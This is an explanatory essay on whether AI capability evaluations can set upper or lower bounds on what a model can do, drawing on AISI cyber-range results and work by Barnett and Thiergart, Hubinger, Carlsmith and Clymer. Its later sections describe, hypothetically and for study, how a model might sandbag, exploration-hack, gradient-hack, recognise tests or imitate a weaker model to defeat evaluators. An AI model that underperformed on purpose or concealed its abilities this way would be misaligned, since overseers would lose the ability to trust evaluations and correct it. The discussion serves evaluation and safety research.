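# When model evaluations can be trusted to bound what an AI model can do

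## What it means to bound what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do, using tasks that range from exam questions to simulated attacks on computer networks. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments and outside research groups run them too. The results help developers decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. A score alone is of little use for those decisions. A power company preparing its defences needs a lower bound on capability, meaning the least the model can do, while a developer who wants to call the model safe needs an upper bound, meaning the most it can do. Researchers disagree about whether a test can ever supply an upper bound.

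In April 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a result that illustrates the difficulty. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, did not finish Cooling Tower, a cyber range that represents an attack on an industrial control system. A cyber range is a simulated network that an attacker has to work through step by step. Cooling Tower has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

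AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does not conclude that the model is unable to attack industrial systems. The model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the range, which doesn't show how well it can attack the industrial ones. The token limit also matters, because the model's performance on AISI's ranges was still rising at the maximum of 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of one).

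In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. By then, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot of the model), which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes as much stronger than the earlier version. The May result therefore doesn't settle whether the earlier version could solve Cooling Tower, and anyone who said in April that it could not may have been right.

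A footnote in the same AISI post describes a cleaner case. AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 six hacking tasks, each of which it estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours, and capped the model at 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the tasks on every attempt but failed at least once on the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too. Only the token budget had changed, so the earlier failures were due to the cap.

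### Models, harnesses and elicitation

A language model is, at its core, a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token that might come next. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine those scores. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with this function alone. They treat everything around it, including the rule for picking a token and the instructions that precede the user's message, as background conditions of a test. On their convention, two checkpoints with different weights are two models, so the May success on Cooling Tower doesn't prove anything about the April model.

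A model needs a harness to act. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and a chance to retry. A model that works through a task over many steps inside a harness is an agent. The choice of harness can determine whether an ability appears at all. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a harness which keeps track of progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. OpenAI's example is compaction, which preserves the useful part of a long working record as the interaction grows. GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with compaction than without it.

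Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques: prompting the model to plan or to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

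Fine-tuning is additional training of a finished model, either on worked examples or on the model's own attempts, with a reward for the good ones. It changes the weights, so strictly it produces a different model, but evaluators treat it as a form of elicitation because a little training can bring out something the original model was already close to doing. Longer training can also teach a new skill, so anyone who counts fine-tuning as elicitation has to state how much was done and on what data.

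Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted. A chatbot's refusal to write malicious code shows a propensity, but it doesn't show whether the code would have worked. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger (2023) defines a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it were trying to. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction between competence and performance, using an imaginary expert named Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he has not lost the ability. Propensity still affects capability results, since a model that refuses a task or deliberately underperforms on it (sandbagging) scores lower than it could.

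### Scores, maxima and bounds

A little notation keeps these things apart. Let S(m, e, t) be the score of model m under elicitation procedure e on task t. The procedure includes the harness, the prompts, the token budget, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning that starts from m. For simplicity let the score be a success rate between 0 and 1. Now let E be a set of procedures that someone is willing or able to use. The capability of m on t, relative to E, is the best score that any procedure in the set would get:

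max S(m, e, t), taken over all e in E.

The elicitation gap is the difference between this maximum and the score the evaluator measured.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that machine-learning practitioners already think along these lines. Under what they call the orthodox analysis, a model can do something if it does so reliably under at least one set of background conditions. They object that this counts coincidences as abilities. A model told to answer 57 to every question will give the correct sum of 23 and 34 without adding anything. Their own account therefore requires that the model would succeed reliably if it "tried", in a sense they define for machines. So E should exclude any procedure that gives the model the answer.

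A lower bound is easy to establish, because the maximum is at least as high as any valid score from a procedure in E. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows. A new harness from a project named Naptime raised this to 71% with a single attempt per flaw, and to 100% with several. Each figure was a correct lower bound when it came out, but 5% was far too low as an estimate of the maximum.

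A lower bound needs only one good run, but an upper bound u on the maximum holds only if S(m, e, t) ≤ u for every procedure e in E, including those nobody has run. Any interesting E contains too many procedures to try, since the possible prompts alone are practically endless. An upper bound therefore always needs an argument, in addition to the data, that the untried procedures would do no better than the tried ones, or not much better.

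Neither bound means anything until evaluators specify E, including whose skill the set represents and what budget it assumes. AISI notes that malicious users differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computing they can pay for. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but doubt that they can match a state. OpenAI defines maximum elicitation as a search for the strongest credible performance "under a defined budget". McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, want evaluators to report capability as a function of compute used instead of as one number.

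What a model can do also depends on the user's access to it. A paying customer can usually only send text to the model through the developer's service, where refusals and filters limit what the customer can get from it. Someone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals out and fine-tune the model on the task. Barnett and Thiergart observe that if the weights leak, attackers are in much the same position as the evaluators.

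Regulators have begun to ask for something like a named E. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign the code to match their elicitation to both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected context of use. This requirement specifies whose procedures count but leaves the company to work out what those people can do.

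Adding procedures to E can raise the maximum but never lower it. A lower bound for one set of procedures therefore holds for every larger set that contains it, and an upper bound holds for every subset. The reverse inferences are not valid. Suppose a developer's staff get a model to carry out an attack by using a helpful-only version, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. Their success is a lower bound for a thief who has the weights and the skill to make such a version, but not for a customer using the version that refuses harmful requests. If a team that is only allowed to write prompts fails at the same attack, its failure is some evidence about what customers can do but almost none about what the thief can do.

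### What a run of failures is worth

Even for a single procedure, a finite test leaves the score uncertain. Suppose a model attempts one hacking task 30 times under the same procedure and fails every time. Its observed success rate is zero, but a model with a true success rate of 5% would also fail all 30 attempts about 21% of the time, so the test does little to rule out a rate that high.

Statisticians handle this by asking for the largest success rate that remains reasonably compatible with the record. Let p be the true rate. If the attempts are independent, all 30 fail with probability (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

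p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

After 30 straight failures, the 95% upper limit on a model's success rate is about 9.5%. A model with any higher success rate would fail 30 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 9.5% per attempt, someone who can try 50 times has a 1 − 0.905^50, or about 99%, chance of succeeding at least once. A model that failed every trial in an evaluation could therefore still be almost certain to succeed for an attacker who makes enough attempts. In the notation, 50 attempts under e are another procedure e′, and a score of at most 0.095 under e is compatible with a score of 0.99 under e′.

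The same arithmetic for other lengths of test shows how slowly the comfort accumulates.

| Failures in a row, no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 2,920 | 0.1% | 5% |

Real tests fall near the top of this table. AISI's figures for its ranges are based on ten attempts by each of the strongest models, and McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each task under each of their conditions. So few attempts are understandable when one may use 100 million tokens, but even if a model fails all of them on a single hard task, the result cannot rule out a success rate of one in four.

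How much a low success rate matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of one success alongside the success rate. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 9.5% of the time, a success takes between ten and eleven tries on average. That is no obstacle if each try costs little and the attacker can tell when one has worked. Hackers usually can tell, since they either get in or do not. However, a defended network may react to the first clumsy attempt and prevent any more.

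The formula also assumes independent attempts at a single task, and it bounds the success rate on that task. If a model instead makes one attempt at each of thirty different tasks, the formula bounds the average success rate over the collection the tasks came from. That average can be low even if the model solves some rare kind of task every time.

Most importantly, the 9.5% accounts only for sampling error in the one procedure that the evaluator ran. If a model had failed ten thousand times in a row under AISI's 2.5-million-token cap, AISI would have had a very tight upper limit for the capped procedure but none for the uncapped one. Running more repetitions makes the estimate of S(m, e, t) more precise, but it doesn't test the other procedures in E.

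### From a score to a claim about the world

An official who wants to use a test score to show that a model cannot help anyone sabotage a power station must make four inferences: from the recorded score to a valid one, from the procedure used to the best procedure in E, from the test task to the real task, and from the conditions of the test to the conditions of use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) divides the work similarly, into choosing a measure of risk, building a proxy task, eliciting capabilities, and extrapolating.

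A score is valid if it reflects the ability the evaluator meant to measure. It comes out too high when a model exploits a shortcut in the scoring (reward hacking) or has seen the answers in its training data (contamination). It comes out too low when the model refuses, deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), or faces a task that a fault has made unsolvable. An inflated score can't support a lower bound, because the model didn't demonstrate the ability being measured, while a deflated score can lead people to set an upper bound that the model can exceed. Cooling Tower has a related problem even if every log entry was accurate, because a failure in its IT sections doesn't measure skill with industrial controls.

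The next step is to infer the maximum over E from the result of the procedure that the evaluator ran. GPT-5.5's token cap is an issue at this step. The largest known errors at this step have come from tests that nobody would call badly run.

Even a correct maximum applies only to the test task, which is nearly always a proxy, a safer or cheaper substitute for the task that worries people. Evaluators don't test a model on a working power station, for example. In terms of Harding and Sharadin's vase example, if the evaluator has only Yuan vases, Kevin's success with them is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two are similar. A proxy can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate what the model can do on the real task. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a proxy may be too narrow, and that an unconstrained setting may allow approaches the evaluators never tested, which would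 make the real task easier than the proxy.

What a model can do also depends on the conditions in which it is used, including whether anyone is defending the target. AISI's other range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The April version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. It does not claim more because its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The lack of defenders makes a pass less informative about real networks but a fail more informative, since a model that cannot cross an undefended network by a given procedure is very unlikely to do better by the same procedure on a defended one.

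Conditions also change after the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives the example of a model that uses other models as tools, including ones that did not exist when the evaluators did their work. These later models add elements to E that nobody could have listed at the time, so an upper bound that was sound on the day of the test may no longer hold.

Researchers have taken three positions on what evaluations can show about the limits of a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but that present methods cannot establish a maximum. Hubinger argues that fine-tuning a model on the task in question can reveal what it is able to do, as long as the model cannot interfere with its own training. Redwood Research argues that a developer can make a case for a maximum that applies to specified users and a specified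 deployment, if the developer repeats the tests as methods and conditions change.

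## The view that evaluations can only show a minimum

Some developers defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Such a case often includes the claim that the model failed the tests for some dangerous ability and so probably can't do harm with it. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think this inference is unsound, and that more testing of the same kind won't repair it. Their argument runs like this:

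1. A model that completes a task in a test can do that task.
2. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out the best the model can do.
3. Better prompts, new tools or further training may let the same model succeed at a task it has failed.
4. So a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Few people dispute the first step. A model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but its score may not predict how well it would carry out real attacks, which don't come from a standard set.

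The argument for this view depends mostly on the possibility that the evaluator missed a method that would have worked. A failure looks the same whether the model can't do the task or the evaluator tested it badly. Even if the score levels off after ten more prompts, all ten may have missed the same trick. The main evidence that this happens in practice is that GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher on CyberSecEval 2 once it had a better harness.

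Barnett and Thiergart also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from the material in front of it during a task. If a dangerous task needs five skills and tests show a model half competent at three of them, it is hard to predict whether the model would learn the rest while doing the task. Even a model that narrowly fails a test of every skill might learn enough to succeed. Testing each part of a dangerous task separately therefore doesn't produce an upper bound either.

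### Why misuse is easier to assess than autonomy

The argument has an important exception. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, evaluators only need to consider the abilities that people can draw out, because attackers can't use the others. In the notation used earlier, E contains the procedures that attackers could run.

Evaluators then have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, which is a more modest goal than finding everything the model can do. As long as the weights don't leak, evaluators can also give themselves advantages over attackers, such as using a helpful-only version of the model and fine-tuning it.

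Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle but that current evaluations very probably miss important threats or draw out too little of what a model can do. One obstacle is that governments classify what their own hackers can do, so an outside evaluator doesn't know what standard to beat. On the other hand, a state with skilled staff may find it easier to carry out an attack directly than to get useful help from a mediocre model, although that changes once a model exceeds human ability or makes attacks cheap to automate.

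The exception doesn't apply to autonomous systems. A system that pursues its own goals might use abilities that no evaluator found, so E has to include whatever the system could devise for itself. Fine-tuning helps when humans can supply worked examples, such as known software flaws, but not with a type of flaw that nobody has discovered, because, as the paper notes, there are no examples to train on.

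Evaluators may also fail to test for an ability because they never thought of it. A language model that has also trained on genomic data, for instance, might spot biological threats that people miss. And the tests may come too late, since a powerful system could do harm during training or use inside the company.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show the latest point at which developers must act, but that a clean result doesn't show that it is safe to wait. They want developers to set their red lines, the results that would halt development, much lower than if evaluations were reliable.

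### Declaring the assumptions

An earlier paper by the same pair, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), suggests how regulators could respond to this. It lists ten assumptions that a developer makes when it argues for safety from test results. Three concern existing models, and the other seven concern forecasts about future ones. These forecasts usually rely on precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model should be capable of basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

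| Models | What has to be true | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps justifiable for misuse; much harder for autonomous systems, which may notice routes that people miss |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one | Perhaps justifiable for misuse; no clear way to justify it for autonomous systems |
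| Existing | Evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately | Perhaps justifiable for misuse, if evaluators have better access than attackers; no clear way for autonomous systems |
| Future | Evaluators have considered every route to harm open to the next models | Perhaps justifiable for misuse, though not yet; infeasible for autonomous systems |
| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursors | Same difficulties as with proxies for existing models |
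| Future | The dangerous ability cannot arrive without the precursors | No rigorous justification at present |
| Future | Evaluators have drawn out the precursors adequately | Same difficulties as with elicitation for existing models |
| Future | The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch | No robust justification, since nobody can predict the gap's size or whether there is one |
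| Future | Evaluators track everything that raises ability | May be feasible, especially if developers must report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts based on the results are accurate | A track record would help, but none exists |

The assumption about proxy tasks is demanding because success at the proxy has to be necessary for success at the real task. For example, a burglar who fails a lock-picking test can still get into a house through an open window.

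Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Developers could withhold anything that would alert attackers to a new threat. They say development should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts should judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

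According to the table, several of these assumptions have no adequate justification today. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore have to halt any high-risk project whose safety case relied on them, regardless of its test scores. People who think such a halt is warranted will see this as a strength, while others will reasonably ask whether any developer could ever satisfy the rule.

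### Two models with the same answers

Two thought experiments make the same point about assumptions without mentioning effort. Suppose an evaluator uses a black-box test to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The evaluator sends a fixed set of questions and reads the answers, but can't look inside the model.

Suppose first that the answers are alarmingly good. They might come from a model that knows the subject, or from a look-up table that stores only the right answer to each test question. Both would give the same answers on the test, but the table would be useless on any other question.

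Now suppose the answers are bad. They might come from an ignorant model, or from a knowledgeable model that passes any question it recognises as a test question to a weak component and answers every other question as well as it can. The two models again give identical test answers, but this time the difference between them is dangerous.

Nobody believes that today's models are look-up tables, and the switch is a deliberately far-fetched example. But people dismiss these possibilities because of their beliefs about what training tends to produce, or their experience with other models, rather than because of the test. Much of that experience also comes from black-box testing on other questions. People with different beliefs about training can draw opposite conclusions from the same score, and more scores won't necessarily settle their disagreement.

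The look-up table casts as much doubt on a pass as the switch does on a failure, so the two examples give no reason to trust minimums more than maximums. They show only that any conclusion about untested questions needs an assumption, as every inference from a sample does. The difficulty specific to maximums comes from the procedures that nobody has run. It also matters how likely such a far-fetched model is, because being unable to rule it out is a poor reason to expect it.

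### Testing as an estimate of a lower bound

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how likely a set of tests is to miss a dangerous ability. The model places danger on a single scale and assumes that tests can be ordered along it. An AI system's true danger is y, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests above y never detect danger, so there are no false alarms. The test sensitivity, r, is the rate at which tests detect danger at each level of the scale.

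The estimate can then never exceed the truth, and it usually falls short. If y* is a threshold that worries regulators and the system has passed it, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

When the sensitivity r is constant, the chance of missing a system at level y is exp(−r(y − y*)), where y* is the threshold. The paper's illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. The weaker of its two imaginary test suites has just under a 10% chance of missing a system at level 10, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5, since exp(−0.5 × 5) is about 0.08.

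Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators run out of money for hard tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%, or to more than 80% if the threshold itself is above level 6. These numbers are illustrative, but a test suite could plausibly look excellent for years and then fail at the level where models start to become dangerous.

This model doesn't really support the view that evaluations can only show a minimum. Its estimate is a lower bound because its designers chose to study one. They leave an upper-bound version to later work and expect it to need only a minor variation.

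The formula already gives a rough upper bound. Because exp(−3) is about 0.05, a system whose true level was more than 3/r above the detected level would score this low less than 5% of the time. With a sensitivity r of 2, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true level is no more than 1.5 points above the detected level. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the margin is 6 points on a ten-point scale. With 0.1, it is 30 points, which is wider than the scale and so sets no bound.

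So within this model, anyone who knows r can set a maximum, but nobody knows r. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, and concluded that inferring r from real evaluations is difficult. METR's standard errors, for instance, describe how results might vary with a different selection of tasks, but not the chance that the whole evaluation missed an ability. Real tests also produce false alarms, and real dangers can't all be ranked on a single scale.

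### What a grader cannot see

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) shifts the focus from the model to the evaluator. It describes any agent by how it partitions inputs into groups, where inputs in the same group are ones the agent can't tell apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. The central assumption is that an agent's reply to an input depends only on the input's group, which rules out memory carried from one question to the next.

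His worked example has twenty solutions to a problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A grader who checks only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs.

The grader then runs what Mahran calls an echo test, in which it sends a solution and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that solution. One examinee reads both the reasoning and the answer, while another reads only the answer. Both can reply with a valid solution that has the right final answer, so their replies match in all twenty cases and the test doesn't show which of them can follow the reasoning. A third examinee misreads 8 as 3, so it has to give the same reply to both numbers and fails on one of them.

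In general, an examinee can act coarser than it is, but not sharper. If the grader tries every input and each of its groups contains a possible reply, a pass proves that the examinee is at least as sharp as the grader, but not how much sharper it is. Using a sharper grader raises this minimum, but pressing the examinee harder doesn't.

If a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator, however skilled, can tell the two apart from their replies alone. Mahran concludes that a safety case must assume the model's cooperation if it argues from behaviour alone that the model lacks an ability.

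He also assumes that a larger elicitation budget adds distinctions and never removes any. Only his predictions depend on this assumption, not his main result. One of these predictions is that eliciting a concealing model harder won't expose it as long as the concealment survives the elicitation. The assumption is open to doubt because, as he admits, a new prompt can suppress a distinction. It also differs from the fact that the maximum over E can't fall when E grows, which is true by definition.

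The theory's greatest weakness is its distance from actual capability. A model must be able to tell two inputs apart to treat them correctly, but that ability is far from sufficient for doing the task. Mahran concedes that a system that can copy its prompt already distinguishes every prompt from every other, and so passes the echo test without being competent at anything.

The theory shows that a capable enough model could in principle imitate a weaker one. It doesn't show whether any real model would do this or could work out how. Because the theory treats a fine-tuned model as a different model, it doesn't rule out using fine-tuning to expose concealment. And if a model is cooperating, failing an echo test does prove that it lacks a distinction. Anyone with good independent reasons to think a model isn't hiding anything can therefore set much of the theory aside.

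### Certainty and high confidence

These arguments suggest that certainty is probably out of reach, but people rarely need it, and other sciences often infer absence without it. An ecologist who visits a wood five times without finding a certain species of newt can't be sure it is absent, but she may have good reason to think it probably is. Suppose she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the wood had these newts, and suppose each visit has a 50% chance of finding them if they are there. All five visits would miss them about 3% of the time, so the probability that the wood has them falls to about 3%.

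The same reasoning applies to a model. Let π be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and let d be the chance that the evaluators' search would find it if it were there. After a failed search, the probability that the model has the ability is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

If the odds start even, a search with d = 0.97 that finds nothing lowers the probability that the model has the capability to 3%. With d = 0.5, the probability falls only to 33%, and with d = 0.1 it falls only slightly, to 47%. A failed search can therefore be strong evidence that the capability is absent, but how strong depends almost entirely on d.

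This is compatible with the wording of the original argument. Barnett and Thiergart deny that a failure is strong evidence "on its own", and *Declare and Justify* asks for very high probability, not proof. Their main claim is that nobody can supply a trustworthy d. They can reasonably reply that the ecologist in the newt example has a great advantage, because she can measure her success rate in woods where she knows the newts live. Doctors can likewise try a test on patients whose illness they have already confirmed. Physicists looking for proton decay know how many protons are in their tank, how long they have watched, and roughly what share of decays their detectors would catch.

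AI evaluators can count prompts, tokens, staff hours or dollars, but they have no agreed way to convert any of these into a chance of finding an ability. Trying a hundred variants of one weak prompt adds little, because they tend to miss the same abilities. Evaluators can test their methods on models in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability, but such a model may not resemble one that conceals an ability by itself. A model may also try to work out when it is being tested.

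The difficulty is smaller for misuse, where d only has to be the chance that evaluators find an ability *given that attackers could find it*. If evaluators have better access and more time than attackers, they have some reason to think d is high. For an autonomous system, there is no group of people to compare the evaluators with.

In an online discussion headed *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, the essay's author gives up on strict guarantees but thinks probabilistic bounds are achievable. He proposes that evaluators state how much effort they put in, such as a million dollars, ten staff-years and a given amount of computing, and forecast what the model could do with ten, a hundred or a thousand times that effort. They would treat the model differently if the forecast's 95% upper limit crossed a set level. Another participant expects that in practice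 the probability would come from experts' impressions, and considers this an improvement on the present but not a solution.

The proposal does give search effort a unit, but whether that unit predicts anything has to be tested. The CyberSecEval 2 case is a reason for caution, because a record of the effort spent on the first test would not have shown that a better harness could be found. The essay also proposes that evaluators check how wrong their past forecasts were and allow for that error. Without a record of past errors, a 95% limit on what a model can do mostly reflects how confident the evaluators feel.

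## The view that training a model on the task can reveal its maximum

Barnett and Thiergart's doubts concern the prompts and tools that an evaluator never tried. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Evan Hubinger describes training the model on the task before scoring it, which depends less on the evaluator's ingenuity. During training, the model attempts an example, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. Over many examples, this can bring out abilities that no evaluator would have found with a prompt.

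Training on the task should also work on a model that is holding back, because gradient descent corrects deliberate errors just as it corrects others. How reliable this is depends on the kind of training, and Hubinger names the assumption each kind of test needs.

### What each kind of test assumes

In the simplest test, the evaluator gives the model questions and marks the answers, without training it on the task. Nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the test and has a reason to look weak can answer badly on purpose. The evaluator has to assume that the model isn't doing this, and more tests of the same kind can't justify that assumption.

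Disguising the test may not help. Hubinger thinks the model has the advantage because some things are far easier to check than to fake. His example, from the researcher Paul Christiano, is the factors of a very large number called RSA-2048. A computer can easily check the factors by multiplying them, but an evaluator has no practical way to find them. A model that assumed it was being tested until it saw those factors would never mistake a test for real use. Such a model would also behave well in nearly all of its ordinary use, so the example shows that disguises can fail but is weaker as a prediction of how models will act.

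Hubinger concludes that prompt-only tests are safe only for models that lack situational awareness, meaning they don't understand what they are or what is happening to them. He expects more advanced models to have situational awareness, and advises against building regulation around such tests.

A second option is to score the model after reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that rewards a model's own successful attempts. In Hubinger's example, a model learns to rent cloud servers and train other models on them, inside a sealed-off environment. Failing on purpose earns less reward than succeeding, so training should make the model less likely to do it. The evaluator needs to be able to recognise success, but doesn't need to know how to do the task.

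However, reinforcement can only strengthen successes that occur. In exploration hacking, a model avoids succeeding during training, so there is nothing to reward. The evaluator would see no improvement over a long training run, just as they would if the model lacked the ability.

Training on human examples of the task could start the process by pushing the model into some successes. But evaluators usually choose reinforcement learning because nobody can produce good examples. Hubinger suggests training on whatever weak examples people can produce, then using reinforcement learning to look for something better. To keep holding back, a model would have to predict which tasks humans could demonstrate, because on those tasks the examples would train the resistance away. This is sometimes easy to predict. If evaluators can demonstrate how to find deception in other models, but not in the one they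 are training, that model may be able to tell that they can't demonstrate the task in its own case.

The test Hubinger trusts most uses supervised training. An evaluator might collect multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, with their correct answers, and split them at random into two sets. The model trains on one set and is tested on the other. Since both sets come from the same distribution, improvements on one should carry over to the other. The examples also exist before training begins, so the model cannot withhold the successes it would learn from.

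This test still depends on there being no gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with how training changes it. Hubinger thinks this would be very hard, because the model would have to predict how arbitrary changes to its own thinking would affect its results, and then arrange its thinking so that training left the hidden ability alone. He therefore expects supervised tests to be trustworthy until models are "well into the superhuman capability regime", except in unusual designs, such as a model that can edit its own weights.

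Hubinger reached this view by reasoning about training, without running an experiment. Even if no model can resist supervised training, a model's score after training might still fall short of the best it can do, so the score may not be an upper bound. The test also measures only capability, because after a model has been trained on weapons questions, its behavior no longer shows what it would have done unprompted.

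### Tasks whose results can be checked

For many dangerous tasks, nobody has a set of right answers, but people could recognise a success. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, suggests that this may be enough for training. His hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training techniques can get the model to do it.

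Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. Suppose you have a computer that you can't hack, and a blue banana will appear on its screen only if someone hacks it. A model could hack the computer, but there is nothing it would like less. If the hypothesis is right, training the model to make the banana appear will probably work.

"People" here can mean a large team with plenty of money, time and AI assistance. If the hypothesis holds for tasks that people can check alone, they can use models that do those tasks to help check harder ones, then repeat the process with still harder tasks. In the hypothesis, sandbagging also includes cases where a model fails because it doesn't know it has the ability.

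The main argument for the hypothesis is that the weights already contain the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out, using the check as a signal. In an interview that Carlsmith quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares a resisting model to a communist spy on the Manhattan Project, who kept his job by doing good scientific work and went on passing secrets. Shulman replies that nobody was re-engineering the spy's brain every time he helped the project a little more or a little less. Training changes a model in roughly this way.

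The main argument against this view is again exploration hacking. If the model only makes failed attempts at the hack, and nobody knows what a good attempt looks like, training has nothing to reinforce. The researchers Carlsmith consulted mostly answered that the model couldn't be sure what humans and their AI assistants already knew how to do. If it held back on a task they could demonstrate, they could train it on demonstrations. That training might change its goals, which the model would want to avoid.

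Carlsmith points out that this reply changes the subject. The original claim was that training would overcome a model's holding back, but the reply is that holding back would be a strategic mistake for the model. A model with a better idea of what people can demonstrate would risk less by holding back. Carlsmith also states a weaker hypothesis that covers only tasks people can already do, and is unsure whether the stronger one is true.

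The "rare exceptions" also affect how useful the hypothesis is. If it held for 99 tasks in 100, it would be very useful to a developer who wanted an uncooperative model to do valuable work. It would be less useful to an official who has to know whether the model can do one particular task, because that task might be an exception.

The hypothesis is also true by definition if "capable" means that a little fine-tuning would get the model to do the task. A better reading is that a model is capable of a task if a small set of good demonstrations would be enough to train it to do that task, whether or not anyone could write them. The hypothesis is then that evaluators without those demonstrations can get the same result by spending more on training. But the more they train the model, the more likely they are to have taught it something new.

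### Failures without any scheming

Joshua Clymer, writing for Redwood Research in 2025, accepts much of this reasoning. A sandbagging model has a thought such as "I need to do badly here to appear safe", and gradient descent will probably remove that thought if doing so improves the model's results. He also thinks overseers could prevent the worst exploration hacking by suggesting an approach and checking that the model follows it. He worries mainly about "more boring failures", which could happen even to a model that isn't trying to hide its abilities.

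Human examples may be worse than the model's own best method. Supervised training rewards a model for resembling its examples, but models don't always work best the way humans do. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to copy the experts could lower its score.

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond imitation, but only if the grader can recognise better work. If a human grader can't tell superb work from decent work, both get the same reward, and training may teach the model to exploit the grader's mistakes. Clymer thinks this might become a general problem only when models are far beyond human level, since a person can spend a week judging what an agent produced in five minutes. The problem could arise sooner in areas where models have a special advantage. For example,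 a model might recognise the author of an anonymous account from the writing style, while a hurried tester would never think to check for this ability.

Evaluators may also have too few examples, because good demonstrations of hard tasks are expensive. The number needed depends on what the training has to change. Clymer expects training to remove deliberate underperformance quickly, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule like "do not refuse", which models learn from very few examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) gives this some support, reporting that a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered abilities the researchers had deliberately hidden. But if a model underperforms only on rare occasions, its average error hardly changes, so training may not remove the behavior.

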